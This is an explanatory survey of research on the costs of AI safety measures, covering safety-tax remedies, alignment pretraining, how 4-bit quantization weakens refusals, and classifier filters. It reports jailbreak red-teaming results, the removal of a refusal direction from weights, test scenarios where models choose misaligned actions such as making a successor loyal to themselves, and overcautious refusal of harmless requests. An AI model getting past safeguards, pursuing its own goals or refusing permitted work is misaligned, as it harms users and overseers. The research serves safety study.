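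Unlearning is meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Developers usually do this by training the model a little further, which takes far less compute than retraining it from scratch. Because they have to know what to remove, unlearning can be used to answer a deletion request but can't protect people whose data nobody has noticed. A model that stops repeating a passage when prompted for it directly may still produce it in response to a different prompt. Developers therefore need to test the result, and testing methods are still changing. Google Research announced a new auditing framework in June 2026.

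Retraining a model without the disputed data is certain to remove its influence, but a developer who regularly receives deletion requests can't practically retrain for each one. Private training solves part of this problem in advance because, for any single training sequence, the finished model already resembles one trained without it.

Later computation cannot weaken a privacy guarantee unless it uses the protected data again, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). A hospital could therefore fine-tune VaultGemma on its own records without further exposing the pretraining data, but it would need a second round of private training to protect its patients.

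## Teaching refusals and values during or after pretraining

Developers can give a model VaultGemma's privacy guarantee only by building privacy into its training from the start. But they usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests much later, in post-training, when it already has most of its abilities. This training is inexpensive, but it can damage those abilities. Some researchers have therefore moved part of the work into pretraining, by removing dangerous text from the data or adding examples of good behaviour.

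### What safety training did to reasoning models

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues as the first study of the alignment tax. OpenAI met the same problem with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, and reduced the losses by mixing pretraining-style examples into the later training. Sun and colleagues note that this takes extra compute. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a later study in which preference training weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging, which combines the weights from before and after the training, was the best remedy in that study, but a small loss remained.

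The losses can be much larger in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary model of 32 billion weights and a version of it that other researchers had trained to reason at length. They trained the reasoning model on either of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, going through the set five times. Each response in DirectRefusal is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while each response in SafeChain starts with a long chain of thought. They then tested accuracy on maths and science problems and asked 1,000 new harmful questions.

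| Model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than the ordinary model. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but nearly a third of the answers were still harmful. On two other reasoning models, DirectRefusal lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by about 15 points.

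The safety training took 10 minutes on eight chips with DirectRefusal and 15 minutes with SafeChain. In the earlier cost formula, $a$ is close to zero, and lost capability makes up nearly all of the total. The harm scores warrant some caution because an automatic classifier assigned them and some of the questions are mild. One question is a request for "the f word" in Spanish, and the classifier marked a correct answer as harmful.

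Reasoning training had earlier made the model less safe, raising its rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. In this experiment, each new stage of training weakened what the model had learned in the previous stage.

### Updates that overwrite general skills

One proposed reason that safety training can weaken a model's other skills is that the same weights serve many skills, so an update that makes refusals more likely can also change how the model solves equations. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao et al., 2025) tries to prevent this by removing the part of each update that would affect general tasks.

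Take a neuron with two inputs and the weights (2, 1). It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, and a higher output makes the model more likely to refuse. A maths question produces the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and a harmful request produces (1, 0), so the output is 2 in both cases. The most direct way to encourage refusal of the harmful request is to add 1 to the first weight, but this also raises the output for the maths question. The null-space method first measures how far the update (1, 0) overlaps with the maths inputs, by multiplying matching entries and adding them up, which gives 0.6. It then subtracts the overlapping part:

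$$(1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

| Update | New weights | Output for maths question | Output for harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Projected | (2.64, 0.52) | 2.0 | 2.64 |

The projected update strengthens refusal about two-thirds as much as the unprojected update would, and leaves the maths output unchanged. Further steps can make up the difference. But if the harmful request and the maths question produced inputs in the same direction, the projection would remove the entire update.

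For a whole layer with weight matrix $W$, the method collects the activations from general text in a matrix $K$ and allows only updates $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K = 0$. Then

$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer treats that text exactly as before. The allowed updates form the null space that gives the method its name. Niu and colleagues built $K$ from 1,000 samples of common-sense, maths and programming text. Real activations vary at least a little in almost every direction, so the researchers protected only the directions with variation above a threshold. Protecting more directions preserved more general ability but left less room for safety training.

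On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, a standard method that trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers lowered the average over seven general tests from 43.6 to 38.9. The null-space method lowered it only to 43.0, avoiding about 88% of the loss. On one safety test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 7.5% to 0.2% with the null-space method and to 5.7% with the standard one. On Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, standard safety training lowered the average by only a third of a point, so there was little loss to avoid.

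The two methods also use different training algorithms, so the projection may not explain all of the difference in their results. Niu and colleagues ran their own algorithm without the projection, and the model's general abilities fell significantly. A common alternative, which penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, protected those abilities but weakened the safety gains. The projection made each training step only 5–8% slower.

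In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) compared the null-space method with their own and got much weaker results from it than Niu and colleagues had. It cut harmful answers from 2.9% to 1.2% on one model but hardly changed them on three others, including the two that Niu and colleagues had used. General ability hardly changed either, but any method that barely changes a model will appear to have a low tax. Li and colleagues may have tuned the null-space method less carefully than their own. Their method adjusts the probabilities of 50 tokens associated with refusal. With 100 harmful requests as training data, it cut harmful answers from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5 without lowering the model's average ability, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% on Llama 3.

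Sun and colleagues use a similar projection but compare the safety update with updates that would improve general skills. Their results suggest that overwriting is only part of the problem. Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen2.5's instruction-following score from 64.3 to 57.3, and the projection brought it back to 63.0. On Llama 3.1, the projection recovered less than a third of the loss. On a test of robustness to altered text, Qwen2.5 fell from 77.6 to 69.5, and the projection recovered almost none of the loss. The projection also increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data, the kind of remedy OpenAI used for InstructGPT, took 4 hours 5 minutes.

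### Training on text unlike the model's own

Huang and colleagues noticed that training on SafeChain lowered the accuracy of one of their reasoning models by only one point. A larger relative of that model had written the SafeChain responses, so they suspected that training on familiar text reduces accuracy less. Xie and colleagues tested this by having a reasoning model with 7 billion weights rewrite safety examples in its own words before training on them. The model's average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 48.7% with the rewritten ones, which avoided 77% of the loss. With two other datasets, rewriting avoided 58% and 20% of the loss. Training on the rewritten examples made the model almost as safe as training on the originals.

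Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. This suggests that the model could already recognise harmful requests and needed only a little training to refuse them.

Even rewritten examples are fixed texts, and the model must learn to imitate every word of them. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, instead correct the model as it writes. Their method works as follows:

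1. The model, in the role of student, writes its own response to a question.
2. A frozen copy, the teacher, receives the same question with an added instruction. For a harmful question, the instruction encourages refusal. For a harmless one, it encourages a helpful answer.
3. At each point in the student's response, the teacher calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

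In its basic form, the loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $c$ is the added instruction, $q$ the question, $y_{<t}$ the response so far, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a harmful question makes the student begin with "Sure" 80% of the time and the teacher only 5% of the time. Training then makes "Sure" much less likely. Where the two agree, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero and nothing changes. Fu and colleagues found that the disagreement peaks within the first ten tokens and fades after about the thirtieth, so the strongest corrections come near the start of the response.

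The teacher is useful only if the added instruction makes it safer. The researchers wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe response into a safe one. When they trained student models with three of these instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%, the more successful instructions produced safer students.

The next table compares this method with training on a fixed set of responses that the model wrote itself. Accuracy is the average across five tests of maths, science and programming.

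| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Fixed text (%) | Self-distillation (%) | Harmful answers before and after self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 65.9 → 15.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 | 49.2 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 27.3 → 1.9 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 73.3 → 32.3 |
| R1-Distill, 8 billion | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 54.8 → 8.8 |

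The average loss across the five models fell from 3.5 points to 0.4. Two models improved, which would make their tax negative, but the improvement came from programming. All five still lost accuracy on both maths tests, and the smallest model lost almost 12 points on the harder one. The models also refused more harmless requests, which a measure of reasoning alone doesn't capture. They refused between 4% and 12% on average after the training, compared with less than 2% before.

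These remedies have made the tax much smaller on models with up to 8 billion weights, but researchers are still working on the problem. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes another method, which first teaches a reasoning model to consider safety in its chain of thought and then uses reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples.

### Who bears the cost

An average score can also hide large differences between users. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how much less helpful safety training makes a model in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They used harmless questions that sound dangerous, since these are the ones a cautious model is likely to handle badly. For each question they obtained one answer from the ordinary model and one from a copy without its refusals, and a language model judged which was more helpful. The safety cost in language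 $L$ is

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{unaligned answer preferred} \mid L)$$

If the judge preferred the unaligned model's answer on 30 of 100 English questions and 45 of 100 Korean ones, the loss from alignment would be 15 percentage points larger for Korean speakers.

In four models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, safety training generally had greater drawbacks for users of other languages than for English speakers. In most cases, it also reduced harmful answers less in their languages. Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers but still faced greater drawbacks on most of the models. Qwen3 had minor drawbacks in some languages only because its safeguards often failed to activate in them.

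On the hardest set of questions, most of the performance loss came from refusals. On the two easier sets, the models refused few questions, but their answers were often less practical or less complete than those of the unaligned copies, so counting only refusals would miss this loss.

The unaligned copies are the weakest part of the method. To make them, researchers find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to refusal and remove it from the weights. The copy may differ from a model that never had safety training, and the removal could affect some languages more than others. Yoon and colleagues added checks for this, including a repeat of the safety training on matched models. GPT-4o translated the questions, so awkward wording could have changed how the models reacted, and an automatic judge may be less reliable in Thai than in English. With 300 questions per language for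 each model, differences of a few points could also be chance.

### Removing dangerous text before pretraining

The unaligned copies also show that late safety training can be fragile, since anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its refusals. A model that never learned how to make a weapon can't explain how, even after its refusals are removed. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that strict filtering of pretraining text can leave a model ignorant of chosen technical topics.

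Filtering can't prevent misuse that requires only ordinary knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter. A user can also paste the missing information into a prompt or let the model search for it online. Filtering affects legitimate users too, because a vaccine researcher may need the same facts as someone planning an attack.

Tice and colleagues tried a different kind of filter, which removed discussion of AI. They suspected that a model learns to behave badly partly from training on text about badly behaved AI systems, both in fiction and in research on AI risks. A list of blocked terms flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the researchers replaced the flagged text with repeated samples of the rest. They then asked models trained with and without the filter to choose between two actions in various scenarios. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal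 either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. On questions based on articles and similar sources, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Filtering lowered the average score on general tests by only one point.

### Adding good examples

Adding training text worked better than removing it. Tice and colleagues had language models write millions of documents, such as news stories, textbook chapters and film plots, in which an AI system faces a difficult choice. The system behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, with one of the two sets making up about 1% of the training data.

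| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions (%) | Misaligned choices, textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 |

The textbook questions are the better test because the researchers wrote no documents to match them. Good examples often show a system considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas a model trained on filtered data has hardly any information about such situations.

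The effect persisted after post-training, in which all the models received the same 2.15 million example conversations, some of them about safety, and further training on preferred answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model with good examples averaged 45% on seven general tests, and the unfiltered model 49%. Much of the gap came from two tests, one of easy science questions and one of everyday physical tasks, with a difference of 11 points on each. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each design, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

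Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. The added documents did not prevent a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples from misbehaving more generally.

### Early or late

Tice and colleagues also tested adding good examples after pretraining instead of throughout it. They gave a finished base model another billion tokens, half of them from these documents. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen good examples throughout. The model trained on them late also kept slightly more general ability, averaging 47%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the examples rather than from introducing them early.

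The study doesn't show that pretraining is a better time to teach values than post-training. The safety conversations in post-training mainly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions covered deception and the pursuit of power. The same documents might have worked equally well if introduced even later. The researchers also didn't train their models to reason at length, which sharply increased harmful answers in Huang and colleagues' experiment. A developer who teaches values early would have to retest those values after every later stage.

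Mistakes in pretraining take far more computation to correct than mistakes in later training. Each full run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, even for a small model. If a filter misses a collection of dangerous documents or removes useful chemistry, correcting it fully means repeating the run. Adding a billion tokens at the end would take only about 36 hours, assuming chip time is proportional to the number of tokens, though the documents must also be written. Huang and colleagues' refusal training took little more than one hour, so a developer could repeat it thousands of times in the chip time of one new pretraining run. It makes sense to filter out hazardous knowledge early, because later training can't reliably erase it, and to teach refusals and values at the end of pretraining or afterwards, when mistakes are easier to correct.

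## Compressed models and what compression does to refusals

Developers usually train and test a model's refusals with 16-bit weights, but many people run a compressed copy. Kaya (2026) writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, which third parties often make with a single command. These copies need much less memory and are nearly as capable as the originals. But some refuse fewer harmful requests, others refuse more harmless ones, and ordinary quality scores don't reliably show either change.

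### Rounding weights or deleting them

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, but four bits can distinguish only 16. If a group of weights lies between −1 and 1, sixteen evenly spaced levels are about 0.133 apart, so rounding to the nearest level changes a weight by at most 0.067. Basta (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, gives the spacing as

$$S = \frac{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}$$

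where $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the ends of the range and $q_{\max}$ and $q_{\min}$ the numbers of the highest and lowest levels, here 15 and 0. A weight of 0.37 becomes 0.333, which is level 10. The computer stores only the number 10 for that weight, plus the spacing and the lowest value for the whole group.

Groups often contain 32 to 128 weights. Smaller groups tend to span narrower ranges, so the errors are smaller. If every weight in a group lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest error is 0.0067. But each group's settings take up memory, so a 4-bit copy with the groups of 64 that Kaya mainly used needs 4.5 bits per weight.

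A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The group settings bring the 4-bit total to about 39. One Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the 4-bit copy, while the 16-bit original needs at least two.

Pruning deletes weights, either one at a time by setting them to zero or in larger pieces such as whole layers. A simple version deletes the weights closest to zero. Another method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.1 with inputs around 5 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.3 with inputs around 0.2 scores 0.06, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first. Unlike OpenAI's weight-sparse training, pruning starts from a finished dense model. Scattered zeros are equally hard to exploit on current chips in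 both cases.

### When fewer bits save energy

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A chip that reads 3 trillion bytes per second would take 5.3 milliseconds to read a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits, and 1.3 milliseconds at 4 bits. If reading took up all the time, a 4-bit copy would run four times as fast and, at constant power, use a quarter of the energy. Measured savings vary widely and are sometimes zero.

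*From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) reports that an 8-bit copy of a model with 70 billion weights used 1,086 kilojoules to process a set of prompts, 42% less than the 16-bit version's 1,883 kilojoules. These totals include the idle power of every chip assigned to the model, so some of the saving may come from using fewer chips.

Smaller models running on common open-source software gave a very different result. In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) measured the energy these models used per generated token on an H100. The models used about the same energy at 32, 16 and 4 bits, but often two to three times as much at 8 bits as at 32. The software had to convert the compressed weights back to a longer format before multiplying them, which added many small operations. The chip also drew about 120 watts while it waited between operations, so finishing each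 one sooner saved little.

Lower precision saved more energy when a model was reading a prompt, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once and is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. During this phase, lower precision cut the larger models' energy use to as little as a quarter of what they used at 32 bits. Basta likewise found the greatest savings with long inputs and short outputs. The savings are smaller for anyone who already runs a model at 16 bits.

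Energy per token can also be misleading, because a compressed model may write more tokens. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports that 4-bit models used 6–16% less energy per token than 8-bit ones, on average over 29 tasks. On one database task, the 4-bit model used 14% less energy per token but 29% more per completed task, which means it generated about 50% more tokens for each success. *Green LLM Techniques in Action* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization cut energy use by around 60% on multiple-choice questions but increased it on maths problems.

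Serving many users at once can save far more energy than quantization, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a 4-bit model with 32 billion weights used 8.16 joules per token when it answered one request at a time, 0.60 joules with 16 requests and 0.227 with 64. At 64 requests the chip drew 357 watts, so it must have generated about 1,570 tokens per second, or 25 for each user. A laptop with one user can't share the work this way, so the main benefit of quantization there is that the model fits in memory.

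### Rare cases behind a stable average

Compression can do damage that average accuracy doesn't reveal. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared image classifiers with very different numbers of weights. The classifiers had similar overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a small subset of images.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A classifier is right on 931 of 980 ordinary photographs and 19 of 20 unusual ones, for an accuracy of 95.0%. After pruning, it is right on 933 ordinary photographs but only 10 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy falls only to 94.3%, but its accuracy on the unusual photographs falls from 95% to 50%.

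*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) traces unequal accuracy losses to differences between groups in the size of their gradients and in the curvature of their error with respect to the weights. Retraining the pruned model with a method designed around these two factors removed most of the disparity. Large gradients also put small groups at a disadvantage in differentially private training.

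*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantizing language models switched 5–13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. It also cites a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased. Responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change if the original model was uncertain about them.

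### Whether quality scores reveal lost refusals

Early safety results for quantization were fairly reassuring. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) cites *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) as finding that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness. In *LLMCBench* (2024), a benchmark of compression methods, quantized models scored above 95 for overall trustworthiness, while pruned models scored below 95, and below 90 when the pruning method deleted scattered weights.

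Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a developer can skip safety tests if a quantized copy still does well on quality tests, in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. He made 45 compressed copies of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Thirty-four used GGUF, a family of formats popular for running models locally, at six levels of compression. The other 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. He ran each copy on 735 quality prompts and 468 prompts that tested refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), truthfulness and bias.

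The quality score measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning. In nine copies, this score fell by no more than two percentage points while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten. Seven of these nine were among the 11 copies compressed with AWQ or GPTQ. The table gives some of the worst cases.

| Model | Method | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
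|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GGUF, lowest precision | +2.4 | −12.3 |

No quality measure consistently predicted safety. Each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures was correlated positively in some models and negatively in others.

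The measured losses depend on how refusals are counted. When a language model judged the answers, the largest change in any GPTQ copy was 51 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. All nine copies stayed in the same category under its labels. But no person checked the labels, and the results may not apply to models much larger than 7 billion weights.

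### Rounding error compared with random noise

Other studies disagree about whether quantization weakens refusals. Kaya cites an audit of 66 quantized models that found no method was consistently the safest. One possible explanation is that refusals are sensitive to any small change in the weights, with effects that differ between models. Another is that the particular pattern of rounding errors matters. Kaya tested both explanations on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights each.

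In the first test, the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and Kaya measured how often they continued with harmful content. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 did so 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. In the second test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the beginning. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. The third model, Qwen3, did not change significantly in either test.

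The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

To find out whether the pattern of rounding errors mattered, Kaya altered the original weights in other ways. In the earlier example, rounding turned 0.37 into 0.333, an error of −0.037. Reversing the errors in one copy would turn 0.37 into 0.407, and halving them in another would turn it into 0.352. Six more copies had random changes of the same overall size as the rounding errors. Three used the real errors, shuffled among the weights of each group, and three used Gaussian noise. The table gives the change in harmful replies, in percentage points.

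| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5, compliant start supplied | Llama 3.2, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding errors | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Errors halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Errors doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random changes, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Random changes, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

In both models, the real errors had a larger effect than any of the six random changes, and the effect grew steadily as the errors got larger. This supports Kaya's conclusion that the particular rounding pattern matters. But six random copies give only a rough idea of how much effect noise can have, and two of the shuffled Llama copies moved by 6 and 7 points in the same direction as the real one. Up to a third of Llama's change may therefore not depend on the direction of the errors.

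The size of the first result is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 800 of the replies by hand without knowing which copy had produced them. By those labels, the increase for Qwen2.5 was 19.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 33. Most of Qwen2.5's replies reached the 128-token limit, and the automatic judge often missed harmful replies that had only begun to comply.

Kaya's and Kadadekar's results for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights show that users can infer little about safety from the name of a compression method. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy refused harmful requests 21 percentage points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's complied with jailbreak prompts 5 points less often. Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused 23 points less often, and Kaya's showed no significant change. The two researchers used different prompts and software, either of which could explain the disagreement. Their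 results agree for Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format. It caused no significant change in the two models that Kaya tested it on, and Kadadekar's judge found changes of less than 3 points in all six of his.

### Why refusals might be fragile

Refusals seem to depend mostly on the first few tokens of a reply and on a single direction in the activations, which Yoon and colleagues removed to make their unaligned copies. Compression could therefore damage refusals while leaving most abilities intact, if its errors affected those tokens or that direction. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about pruning in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*. Standard methods keep the weights that matter most for general performance, which may not be the ones that matter for safety.

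There is much less evidence that ordinary quantization weakens refusals in this way. Kadadekar identified the 5% of neurons in each layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization errors were 1.39 times as large for these neurons as for the others, but this was equally true of copies whose refusals did not weaken. The refusal direction also barely changed in any AWQ or GPTQ copy, with a similarity to the original above 0.97, where 1 means identical.

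Kaya measured how far each copy's activations had moved along that direction. The activations had moved the expected way in both affected models, but they had also moved in copies whose behaviour had not changed. Across all copies, the link between activations and behaviour was weak for Llama and not statistically significant for Qwen2.5. Neither researcher can yet predict from a model's internals which copies will lose refusals.

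### Repairing safety during compression

Since quantization already adjusts the whole model, a developer can try to restore safety in the same step. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, did this for models that had lost refusals during fine-tuning. Their method works as follows:

1. For each layer of the original, safe model, train a probe that separates the activations of harmful requests from those of harmless ones. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.
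2. Quantize the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, with adjustable settings for how to scale and clip the numbers before rounding.
3. For harmless requests, choose settings that keep the layer's output close to what it was before quantization.
4. For harmful requests, choose settings that move the activations further onto the harmful side of the probe's boundary.

The penalty for a harmful request is

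$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}\right)$$

where $h$ is the quantized activation and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. If the probe's total $w \cdot h + b$ is −1, so that the request looks harmless, the penalty is 1.31. If the total is 2, the penalty is only 0.13.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on data containing up to 20% harmful examples. The model's harmful score averaged 37.3 after fine-tuning and 7.6 after the repair, compared with 12.7 for the best rival method. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. The repair can take as little as 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, so $a$ in the earlier formula is tiny. But these copies used 8 bits and their safety problems came from fine-tuning, so the results don't show that the method can prevent the losses Kadadekar found in 4-bit copies.

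Pruning can also increase refusals if the developer deletes different weights. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, adapted Wanda to score each weight twice, once on a model's unsafe responses and once on its safe ones. They then deleted about 3% of the model, choosing weights that scored much higher on the unsafe responses. In a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0% and the score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13. The pruned model ran no faster, so this method trades usefulness for safety rather than saving energy. The pruning had similar effects on an 8-bit copy of the model.

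### Testing the copy that people will use

Kaya and Kadadekar both conclude that developers have to test each compressed copy directly. Checking how well the copy predicts text is not enough. In Kaya's Llama model, halving the rounding errors barely changed prediction but reduced compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points.

A useful test gives the original and the copy the same prompts and compares the totals, not individual answers. Even 8-bit copies changed the label on 3–10% of Kaya's prompts, but the changes largely cancelled out. In the Llama result, 54 of the 400 jailbreak prompts succeeded only on the original and 13 only on the 4-bit copy. The copy's total was therefore 41 lower, a difference far too large to be chance.

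Small samples can overstate how much compression weakens refusals. On a first set of 200 prompts, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3 complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On 400 new prompts, the increase was only 3.8 points and no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a compressed model can get worse on one kind and not another. Li, Huang and colleagues would add tests of privacy and of resistance to altered inputs. They note that compression can impair a model's tool use even when its general abilities hold up. Kadadekar's tests left out long conversations and languages other than English. Rare languages and topics should be scored separately, given Hooker and colleagues' findings.

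Safety testing can be cheap for models of this size. Kadadekar's tests took about 35 hours of chip time for all 51 versions, including the six uncompressed or least compressed ones used for comparison, and running the main judge took another 15. That is about an hour per version, which costs less than a dollar at the \$0.77 an hour he paid to rent a chip for the larger models. Prosvirnin and colleagues propose a faster check, which uses a model's activations to detect whether it recognises a request as dangerous before it writes anything. But a model can recognise the danger and still comply, so this check can't replace reading its replies.

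Developers can also avoid most of the risk by compressing less. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed significantly after correction for multiple tests, and the largest change among Kadadekar's four was 2.6 points. An 8-bit copy of a model with 70 billion weights needs 35 gigabytes more memory than a 4-bit copy, which is easy to provide in a data centre but usually not on a laptop.

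## Filters that check each conversation with a deployed model

A company that runs a model in its own data centre can supplement the model's refusals with a filter, a separate classifier that checks each conversation and stops the reply if the subject is too dangerous. A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't make the model worse at maths, as refusal training sometimes does. But it has to check every conversation, and almost all of them are harmless. In January 2025, Anthropic's filters added about 24% to the cost of running the model. A year later, the company had reduced this to about 1%.

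### The first filters

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) made their filters from language models. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. They had a language model write example conversations about these subjects, then used the examples to train one classifier that reads users' prompts and another that reads the deployed model's replies.

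The prototype was hard to get past but refused far too much. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No single method produced answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

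An improved version used smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of traffic, or 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The team estimated this cost from the prices of input and output tokens. An average conversation had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, so the classifiers used most of their compute to read prompts.

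In the earlier cost formula, $b$ was therefore about 0.24. A service that answers a billion queries a day at one cent each would pay an extra \$2.4 million a day. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system at Anthropic, and they write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the original system's overhead and refusals had limited its use.

### One classifier for the question and the answer

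A reply can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question, so Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. This "exchange classifier" used about 50% more compute, because a model the size of Haiku now read the replies instead of a smaller one.

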